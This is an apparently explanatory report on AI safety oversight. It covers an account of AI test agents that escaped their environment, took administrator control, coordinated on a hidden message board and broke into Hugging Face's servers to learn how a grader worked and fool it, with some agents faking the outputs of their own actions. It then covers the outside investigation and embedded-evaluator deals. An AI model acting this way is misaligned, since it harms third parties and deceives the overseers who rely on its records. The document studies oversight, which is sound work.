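Researchers also asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption from section 1201, which the office can grant every three years. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that in October 2024 the office refused to exempt research on the "trustworthiness" of AI. Shira Perlmutter, the head of the office, concluded that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their own platforms and not from section 1201, according to Law360's *AI Researchers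 Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* reports that the office also found too little evidence that the law had deterred them. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a government agency that the office must consult, had supported an exemption.

The refusal was less damaging than it sounds. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomed the reasoning because that reasoning implied that common AI research methods do not violate section 1201. But the decision did not address terms of service or account bans, the obstacles that Perlmutter had identified.

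Security researchers have more protection from criminal prosecution than safety researchers. The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but a test for racist answers or bad medical advice may not count as security research. CyberScoop describes HackerOne's statement as an attempt to get companies to offer similar protection for AI. Longpre and colleagues suggest that guaranteed protection from prosecution might need a new statute, while a company's promise could still deal with civil claims. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre pointed out in a June 2024 memo, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, that Congress had encouraged companies to protect security research but not AI safety research.

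Other legislation concerns what happens after harm. The EU's AI Act requires serious incidents involving high-risk systems to be reported, which may lead companies to build better reporting channels. An American bill, SB 3444, would have limited developers' liability for mass harm. OpenAI testified for it in April 2026 but withdrew its support after a public backlash, while Anthropic opposed it from the start. As Barton-Cooper and Gleave or FLARE-AI describe them, neither measure would protect a researcher who breaks a company's terms to find a flaw before anyone is hurt.

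## Outside engineers and investigators in the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to do this. Hugging Face's engineers shut the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found evidence that its agents were involved.

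### How the two companies connected their evidence

OpenAI says in its technical report that it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as an ordinary customer to find out whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI's staff to strange activity in their own research systems, which they did not yet connect with Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face login details among files that the agents had stored outside OpenAI. Hugging Face's staff had already replaced two of those logins during their own investigation, and had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, and Hugging Face published a technical account on 29 July.

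OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents left notes for one another, and reaching parts of the internet that were off limits. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert that staff traced to ExploitGym, the set of hacking tests that later led to the intrusion. The on-call staff advised that the tests could continue. After an outage on 4 July, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of an internal system. The responders made repairs and restarted the tests on 7 July. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages at the time, and that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

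This differs a little from the shared blind spot described earlier, because several employees saw the signs but treated them as problems with a test. Hugging Face's engineers had a simpler judgement to make, since no outsider had a legitimate reason to be on their production servers.

Hugging Face's logs did not show why the agents had attacked, because OpenAI held the agents' instructions, their messages to one another and their chain of thought.

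### The terms of the investigation

OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings and suggest improvements to its technology and procedures. CrowdStrike worked for OpenAI's lawyers, which is common after a breach and can keep an investigator's conclusions confidential.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that may misbehave, for a separate study of the agents' behaviour. The study, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, was on contract to METR.

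OpenAI paid the investigators no fee, in line with METR's usual policy, but gave them free API credits, and they estimate they used about $400,000 worth. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask staff for data. They also could not query the unreleased research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident and said its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

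The outside investigators agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test itself had encouraged their behavior. OpenAI added the last question. It found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Many of the unsolved tasks were probably impossible, which gave the agents a reason to look for ways to cheat.

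The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the material that the investigators saw dated from 7 July or later. They could not examine the agents' use of message boards during training, which had begun in May, or the break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which continued until 19 July. The terms also excluded several broader questions:

- whether the incident was part of a pattern
- whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances
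- how training had produced the behaviour
- how well OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and repairs had worked

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could publish the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other information that was not already public. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw chain of thought. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, citing intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased other passages and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also redacted details of how it trained and used the research model, and some figures on the scale of the tests. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it.

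### Why two days became six

The investigators originally had two days, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. OpenAI invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in their evidence.

| Dates on site | Evidence available | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts chosen by OpenAI, then about 200 more; the full message board arrived late on the last day | A draft that warned against confident conclusions |
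| 5–6 August | The same transcripts, with more time to study them | A clearer account of the agents' reasoning, and evidence that most of the relevant activity was missing |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts in total | The published timeline and most of the published analysis |

To find out how much was missing from their transcripts, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could match only three of those to an agent in the transcripts. With such a small sample, the true share could plausibly have been anywhere from 4% to 48%. OpenAI then repeated the check on about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the activity.

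After OpenAI had supplied the larger collection, the investigators drew another 100 messages. This time they found the exact action behind 93 of them and the likely author of six more. If p is the share of messages whose authors are missing from the transcripts, the 95% upper bound on p after one miss in 100 satisfies

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ + 100p(1 − p)⁹⁹ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 4.7%

The agents in the collection therefore wrote at least 95% of the messages, if the sample was representative. Parts of their transcripts were missing, so the investigators estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the actual activity.

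This check was the outsiders' most useful contribution to the evidence itself. OpenAI had selected the original transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, and a report based on that selection would have left out most of what happened. The check has one weakness: OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so comparing them could not reveal an agent missing from both. The investigators had no sign of such a gap, but they relied on OpenAI's assurance that the transcripts were unredacted.

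The investigators also relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, many of which were millions of words long. Even if each contained only a million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 working years to read them all. The investigators gave most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that about 5% of the agents in the attack had also run on.

These analysis agents were often unreliable. One missed a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a harmless test, and the analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues checked samples by hand, but the analysis agents produced well over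 a thousand pages. The researchers say they can't rule out that the model deliberately misled them, although they did not catch it doing so.

### What the outsiders added

OpenAI's report details the damage, including four private code repositories that the agents downloaded from Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and that about 700 of those agents joined the attack. OpenAI had intended the agents to work in isolation. From the list of stolen files alone, a reader might not have realized that hundreds of agents had divided the work.

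The two reports also differ on the motives that the agents wrote in their chain of thought. OpenAI says the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". Wijk and colleagues found that many agents had already worked out how to produce correct answers within hours of setting up the message board. They held back because they expected an automatic scorer to read the record of their work and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how that scorer worked.

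The agents were wrong about the scorer. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI was not using such a check, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

The evidence on motive comes from 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An analysis agent judged that 97 of them sought information about the scorer or access to it, and that 89 sought solutions or records of earlier attempts. When required to pick one main motive, it picked the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these judgements carefully, and they thought the two motives were often hard to separate. The evidence shows that many agents sought more than the answers, but the percentages are rough.

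The difference matters for preventing another incident. If agents break into other companies' systems to steal answers, a developer can make such break-ins less likely by keeping the answers somewhere else. That would not stop agents that already have the answers and are trying to fool the scorer. OpenAI reports that the agents tried to deceive the automatic graders, so the disagreement is mostly about how important this was in the attack on Hugging Face.

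The reports are harder to reconcile on whether the agents falsified evidence. OpenAI says it observed attempts to manipulate records of the agents' actions, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which agents had faked the output of some of their own actions. Both statements may be true, because a log can accurately record a faked output, but an investigator who trusted such a log would be misled about what the agent had done. The falsifications were small, obvious experiments, which Wijk and colleagues noticed only after receiving the larger collection of transcripts.

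Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, or questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One decided not to take part. A search of the full collection found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none in which it did so. The agents mostly aimed to deceive automatic systems, and both OpenAI and the outsiders found little evidence that they were trying to hide from people. Their agreement gives this finding some support, though both had to use AI to search the records.

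### What they could not check

The investigators had to rely on OpenAI's account for several facts about the period before the attack. OpenAI told them that agents first gained administrator access on 26 June and that a clean installation on 6 July had erased the earlier message board. The investigators saw only one transcript from before that date.

Wijk and colleagues also could not be certain that the later message board was intact. By the time OpenAI copied it on 20 July, agents had enough control of the surrounding systems to change or delete messages fairly easily. Wijk and colleagues found failed attempts to delete messages and thought it unlikely that agents had altered the copy much, but they had no transcripts from the final days.

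The largest gap concerns OpenAI's conduct. Outsiders could not use this investigation to judge whether staff should have stopped the tests on 27 June, or whether the repairs of early July were adequate. OpenAI describes both episodes fairly frankly in its report, but the investigators did not see the report before publication and had no mandate to confirm it. In September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI when its board's safety committee had learned of the breaches and what part the committee had played in the work with independent auditors.

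OpenAI also says that the protections on its commercial products would have caught most of the dangerous actions. In a new test, it says, the production version of its coding software and instructions cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1% of the earlier level. The investigators thought OpenAI's hacking filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but their terms did not cover testing this. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of whether its customers are better protected, though the account of what the agents did is partly independent.

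### A good precedent or a controlled inquiry

METR and Redwood called the exercise "an excellent precedent" for independent investigation of incidents in which AI systems misbehave. That was a reasonable judgment, because OpenAI let them investigate while its own inquiry was still under way, gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and raised their data-processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. It also helped them show that its original selection of evidence was inadequate. The published report includes many details that a company might have preferred to leave out, such as the number of agents involved.

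Critics replied that no other industry would call such an inquiry independent. OpenAI had chosen the dates, agreed on the questions in advance and kept the right to remove anything confidential. Three people had a few days to study a very complicated event, with help from a model that had taken part in it. Some critics pointed out that METR's chance of investigating the next incident depends on OpenAI's goodwill. One wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American air accidents, required by law if companies would not grant it voluntarily.

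Wijk and colleagues concede part of this in a footnote. They write that METR's work depends on good relationships with companies, and that they knew during the investigation that they might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They say these considerations "impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their main claims and conclusions.

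The admission is unusually candid, and it supports Bak-Coleman's point about the hope of future access. Outsiders cannot easily tell how that hope affected the report. OpenAI commented on drafts four times between 2 and 24 August, and the investigators say they responded by making corrections and changing the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Some of those changes probably made the report more accurate and others may have made it gentler, but readers cannot tell which changes did which without seeing the drafts.

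The analysis seems independent, but the inquiry as a whole only partly so. The investigators interpreted the evidence themselves and openly acknowledged where it was weak, but OpenAI decided which events they could examine and which confidential facts they could publish. The critics' objections are therefore strongest on the subjects that the inquiry's terms excluded. They are much weaker against the findings on scale, which the investigators could test against a large and nearly complete set of records.

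An easy improvement would have been to let the investigators list the questions they wanted to ask but could not. They came close to doing this by comparing their terms with a plan for such investigations that METR had published the day before the investigators reached their agreement with OpenAI. The comparison shows that METR's plan included all the questions about wider patterns, worse behaviour and training.

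### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact at OpenAI. The third, Jasmine Wang, had helped lead the company's work on safety cases.

OpenAI said at the time that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). The researchers replied on 8 October with an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they acted within the company's working norms and that their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak.

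Each of them gives a different reason for the dismissal. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. The letter adds that the investigation was unprecedented, that OpenAI was writing its policies as it went, and that Korbak made every effort to follow them.

Balesni says he heard that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies. He had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, senior leaders knew about this work, and he consulted his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

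Wang's case concerned her access to an executive's email. She says that OpenAI gave her this access for recruitment and that the IT department failed to remove it when she no longer needed it and asked them to. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and, according to the letter, told the executive within minutes. All three also deny being the source of a September article in *The Information* about how hard it might be to monitor OpenAI's new Astra model.

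OpenAI denies that it punished the three safety researchers for their views. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports the company's statement that it dismissed them after an investigation found they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company said the decision was "not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that its work required a high degree of trust. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations.

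NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI said that each of the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. This suggests that contact with METR may have been part of the complaint, but not all of it. OpenAI also released an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The memo strongly endorsed the letter's recommendations. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

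Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three, that Korbak's job included dealing with METR, and that the company cited the handling of information as its reason. They also publicly agree that outside evaluators should work inside OpenAI and that people should be able to monitor its models' reasoning.

OpenAI has not published the rules it says the researchers broke or the evidence from its investigation, and it has not said what information was involved or who received it. The public also does not know whether other employees did similar things and kept their jobs. An employer may have legal reasons to withhold such details, and the researchers have an interest in presenting their conduct well. Without these facts, an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI enforced reasonable rules or punished people for cooperating too closely with investigators. It may also have had different grounds for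 each of the three researchers.

One fear expressed in the letter was that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR. That has not happened. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR as one of four groups that would work inside the company. The fear that employees will say less to outsiders is harder to test, because conversations that don't take place are hard to count. It matters for any future inquiry on similar terms, because Wijk and colleagues could not search OpenAI's systems and depended on employees to explain how the company had assembled its data and to find what was missing.

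The letter therefore asks OpenAI to set out clearly how its staff may work with outside safety organisations. Written rules would help the company protect its secrets and would protect employees, who could show they had followed them. The rules would be most useful if OpenAI and the investigators agreed on them before an inquiry began, so that employees answering questions during a crisis would not have to guess what was allowed.

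## Independent evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion spent six days at OpenAI and had to ask its staff for every record. By mid-November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the companies for longer periods, without waiting for an incident. Anthropic gave six people from METR roughly the same access as its own risk assessment team. OpenAI signed narrower agreements with four organisations, and critics soon complained that its chief executive had promised more.

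### What tests of a finished model miss

Outsiders have mostly tested frontier models through an API, on a nearly finished version, shortly before launch, and the work can be hurried. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR complained that it had less time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in April 2025 than it had for earlier models such as o1. METR expected that more effort would have drawn better performance from the models, so its scores may have been too low. It also noticed that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its own favour. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

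Extra weeks of testing would have improved the scores, but METR already doubted that anyone could manage a model's risks by testing it before release. METR's *Updates* page lists a January 2025 post titled *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. Apollo Research later explained that a model whose aims differ from the developer's might run copies of itself without permission during internal use, or tamper with the training of its successor. Outsiders who test only the version for sale would be too late to prevent this.

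Risk also depends on how a company oversees its model. The same model is more dangerous if the company doesn't monitor everywhere it runs, or if staff respond badly to a worrying alert. OpenAI's on-call staff let the ExploitGym tests continue after the alert of 27 June, and nobody could have predicted that decision from a score on a set of questions.

Apollo's remaining concern is that models recognise tests. Suppose, to simplify, that a model would misbehave in a share r of real tasks, that it recognises a share a of tests, and that it always behaves well when it recognises one. Then

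misbehaviour seen in tests = (1 − a) × r

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks but behaves well whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises half the tests, testers will see misbehaviour in 5%, and running more tests of the same kind would make them more confident in the wrong figure. A model that recognised every test would show no misbehaviour in testing. Evaluators can reduce this bias by reading records of the model's real work inside the company, though a model may sometimes suspect a test there too.

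### From testing models to assessing companies

METR took a step towards assessing whole companies with its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared internal models and non-public information for the exercise, which METR dates to February and March. Apollo cites the report to support its argument that a company's procedures, controls and norms can matter as much as the model.

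GovAI points out that evaluators had typically tested even internal models through an API, so they learned little about how the models behaved in a developer's live systems. It counts a three-week visit by one METR employee to Anthropic in March 2026 as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer, and METR and Redwood's investigation at OpenAI as the second. Both were short and covered a narrow range of activity.

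GovAI argues for working on site partly because an evaluator who finds something odd in a log can ask an engineer what it means and change plans the same day. A developer can also let evaluators examine a sensitive system in a secure room when it would never send the same material outside. If an incident occurs, evaluators who already know the systems and have a contract can start work at once. During the July crisis, METR and Redwood had neither advantage and had to agree terms and learn how OpenAI stored its data.

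Evaluators working inside a developer may come across trade secrets by accident or find misconduct that leads to a lawsuit, and the developer's staff have to spend time helping them. GovAI thinks companies can manage these problems, as they do in nuclear power, banking and food production, where inspectors already work on site. However, the law gives those inspectors their access, while an AI evaluator depends on a contract that the developer can decline to renew.

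### The September pledges and the White House Accord

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the first of the September pledges in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. GovAI quotes him as "unilaterally committing" Anthropic to embedded evaluators, because outsiders need them to verify that developers follow their stated safety practices. He committed to an ongoing arrangement. On 12 September, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support without committing to as much.

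Evaluators tried to define what the promises meant before anyone signed a contract. On 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum published its minimum conditions, signed by the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, among others. The signatories asked for the same access as a company's highly privileged employees, with exceptions for data belonging to customers and other third parties.

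OpenAI gave its own version four days later in a document by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside safety experts. Constantin reports that OpenAI wants assessors to examine its safety cases for training, testing, internal use and public release. They should check whether staff kept to the conditions in a safety case, and whether training rewards a model for deception or for getting around restrictions. They would also test safeguards against jailbreaks, using grey-box access. Developers would have time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

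Anthropic and OpenAI also have obligations under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the relevant commitment as partnering with independent external auditors or evaluators. A developer could arguably meet it by hiring a firm to run tests through an API. Mowshowitz notes that when OpenAI announced its evaluators in November, it presented them as fulfilling the Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. OpenAI's programme may well satisfy the Accord but fall short of that pledge.

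### Anthropic's terms

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving the METR team employee-like access. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) describes the terms in detail in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. The six evaluators have company hardware, desks, and access to internal tools and systems. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risks.

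Anthropic withholds a few categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models. It explains withholding the architecture by comparing evaluators to bank examiners, who also visit competitors. A leak would be damaging, and the architecture usually has little bearing on risk. When it does matter, staff can share it with explicit internal approval. The team works under an enforceable contract and may not share what it learns with the rest of METR, including METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects.

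METR can publish its analysis of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safeguards without the company's permission. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) also reports that Anthropic has no veto. But the company can remove information in categories agreed in advance, such as confidential intellectual property, and it makes the final decision on whether a passage belongs in one of them. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified and how much access it had. Readers will therefore depend on METR to tell them when something important is missing.

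Anthropic reserves this combination of access and freedom for the highest of three levels. At the lowest level, Anthropic decides what information the evaluator needs to answer a narrow question and must approve anything the evaluator publishes. At the middle level, evaluators see more and can publish on the same terms as METR. Anthropic's other partners are still at an early stage and have less information and weaker publication rights.

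One of them is SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. For its earlier review of the February report, SecureBio received the unredacted report and 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months. Anthropic could redact or block the review. SecureBio agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 substantially helping someone to cause a catastrophe with a known chemical or biological weapon was very small but not negligible. For new kinds of weapon, both judged the risk low, with considerable uncertainty. Anthropic may give SecureBio broader access after the current review.

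Accenture, a consulting company, is a less obvious choice. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes red teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity. Accenture knows how large organisations use AI, and it has far more staff than any nonprofit evaluator. It also earns money by helping clients adopt AI, so it has an interest in clients trusting the technology.

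Anthropic pays for Accenture's work directly. It says the money should eventually come from governments or a fund with several contributors, but neither source exists yet. It is also discussing pilots with METR and other nonprofits, which would pay for the pilots themselves. METR can probably afford this, since it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

### OpenAI's four pilots

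OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November. All four share the title "embedded assessors", but their roles differ because OpenAI gives each organisation access for a particular task.

Apollo's six evaluators will spend four months looking for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own or its successors' alignment or controls. OpenAI wants them to assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. In the first stage, they receive selected models and training snapshots, training data, test results, records of changes to training, and behaviour that monitoring systems flagged.

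METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. OpenAI limited the first phase to that run, but METR can set its own priorities within it and change them as it learns more. METR will sample snapshots of the model, transcripts from training and testing, and monitoring records. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a separate assessment of the company's monitoring.

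Transluce will spend six weeks, starting in early December, assessing how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, as well as raw chain of thought, selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents. Transluce can also run some of its own tests. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

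Goodfire will study the internal activity of OpenAI's models to help staff monitor training and correct faults. It will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it also plans to publish findings as the work progresses. Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work may well make the models safer, but its purpose is not to verify OpenAI's safety claims for the public.

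| Arrangement | People and time | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Risks, incidents and safeguards | Close to that of Anthropic's risk assessment team | No veto, but Anthropic can remove agreed categories |
| SecureBio for Anthropic | An earlier review took two months | Chemical and biological risks | For the earlier review, the unredacted report, extra material and written answers | For the earlier review, Anthropic could redact or block it |
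| Accenture at Anthropic | A team led by Faculty | Red teaming, alignment and safeguards | Less than METR's | Weaker rights than METR's |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Attempts by models to subvert controls | Selected models, training records and approved staff | Two reports, subject to redaction |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Interpretability researchers | Monitoring and correcting training | Models' internal activity | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |
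| METR at OpenAI | First phase covers one training run | Misaligned behaviour | Samples of models, transcripts and monitoring records | Public findings, subject to redaction |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Quality of internal alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and documents | Editorial control, subject to redaction and a bar on results about internal-only models |

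Transluce and its staff take no payment from OpenAI, but the company covers their computing costs and provides devices and a temporary workspace. METR's rule against payment applies at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

These terms restrict evaluators less than OpenAI's old ones did. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025, evaluators needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing, and the terms of the agreement were confidential. Transluce was able to publish its main terms before it began.

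### Staff conversations and internal-only models

Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, an evaluator who learns something from an OpenAI employee can publish it only after OpenAI formally attests that it is true or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend. Apollo could check the system's logs for the gap and publish what it found. If it had no access to the logs, it would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal but not the engineer's remark.

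The rule is defensible because employees can be wrong about systems they don't run, and a formal statement makes the company answerable for its accuracy. But asking for confirmation might reveal who had talked, which could worry staff after the autumn's dismissals. The rule also works badly for the facts a company would least like to confirm. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim, readers can infer something from the refusal, but they can't tell whether the claim is a damaging fact or a mistaken rumour that the company's lawyers preferred not to discuss.

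NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI lets Apollo speak freely only with employees on an approved list. The evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to more people.

Transluce can test at least one of OpenAI's internal-only models, but it cannot publish results about such models. The public will therefore see its results only for models that OpenAI has released, although much of the argument for moving evaluators inside companies was about unreleased models. OpenAI's 2025 contracts defined a model as non-public based on its status on the planned publication date. Transluce has not said whether the same definition applies to its work. If it does, Transluce could publish results about a model that OpenAI released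 between testing and publication.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board, will receive the complete, unredacted findings. Transluce takes a disagreement about access or redactions first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives, and finally to the committee, which it can also approach directly if necessary. People with authority over the company can therefore read findings that the public cannot, but the public does not learn through this arrangement how they respond.

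### The dispute over "employee-like" access

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that OpenAI's four assessors had very narrow access. She said that only two seemed really able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. In her view, conversations with staff matter because "they tell you what you're missing". Tomek Korbak, one of the three dismissed researchers, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

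The evaluators mostly agree that their access is limited. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Apollo Research describes its own as "scoped", and its title for the arrangement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, implies that the evaluations are not yet fully embedded. Seven weeks earlier, Apollo had argued that meaningful external testing required evaluators with access equivalent to an employee's. It therefore accepted less than it had said was necessary, but it insisted on what it calls "meta-transparency" rights, which allow it to explain publicly what it could not assess and how redactions affected its conclusions.

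OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Ahmad said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, and had chosen those that mattered most for assessing its safety claims. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with broader and deeper access in early 2027, though they have not settled the details. The lack of standards is a weaker reason for OpenAI's narrower access, because Anthropic also says that no settled standards exist, yet it gave METR much wider access a month earlier. The evaluators' own proposals had also been public since September.

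The main difference between the two companies is that Anthropic lets METR see everything its risk assessors see, apart from listed exceptions, while OpenAI decides what each evaluator needs and permits only that. OpenAI's approach is easier to secure and may be enough for a well-defined question, such as whether a set of alignment tests works. But evaluators can hardly ask for a document they don't know exists. If someone at OpenAI had described the agents' message board in an internal chat in May, an evaluator with access only to selected transcripts would probably not have seen that chat.

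### How the terms compare with evaluators' proposals

Both companies have met the AI Evaluator Forum's call for several evaluators with different expertise, but their record on its other conditions is mixed. The forum wants evaluators to have no other significant business with the company. METR and Transluce more plausibly meet this condition than Accenture, whose main business is helping other companies use AI. Goodfire remains independently owned, but readers judging its findings should know that it recently received a takeover approach.

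The forum would allow redactions only for a limited time and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. OpenAI's right to request redactions of non-public information from Transluce's report is broader. Anthropic's announced categories are closer to the forum's wording, but the company decides how to apply them. OpenAI does better on the demand for unfiltered communication with a company's board, because Transluce can communicate directly with the committee.

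Anthropic comes close to meeting the forum's condition on access, but OpenAI does not. Neither company's announcement does much to protect evaluators from losing future access, the most likely form of retaliation.

Transluce will document its working conditions using AEF-1, the forum's standard for the terms of an evaluation. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* was among the first to use it. The standard cannot force a developer to offer better terms, and it overlooks conflicts of interest that Bak-Coleman has objected to, but it makes poor terms easier to notice.

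GovAI's paper on embedded assessments, published on 21 September, divides the subject into seven design questions. Its recommendations are more demanding than either company's terms.

| Question | GovAI's recommendation | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the controls on those agents, and model alignment | Risks, incidents and safeguards | Mostly alignment and monitoring |
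| How do they gather information? | With the same access as staff who do similar work, and reasons for any refusal | Broadly with that access, apart from listed exceptions | With access set for each task |
| How long do they stay? | Continuously | An ongoing arrangement | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| When do they work? | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents | During training and internal use | At agreed times |
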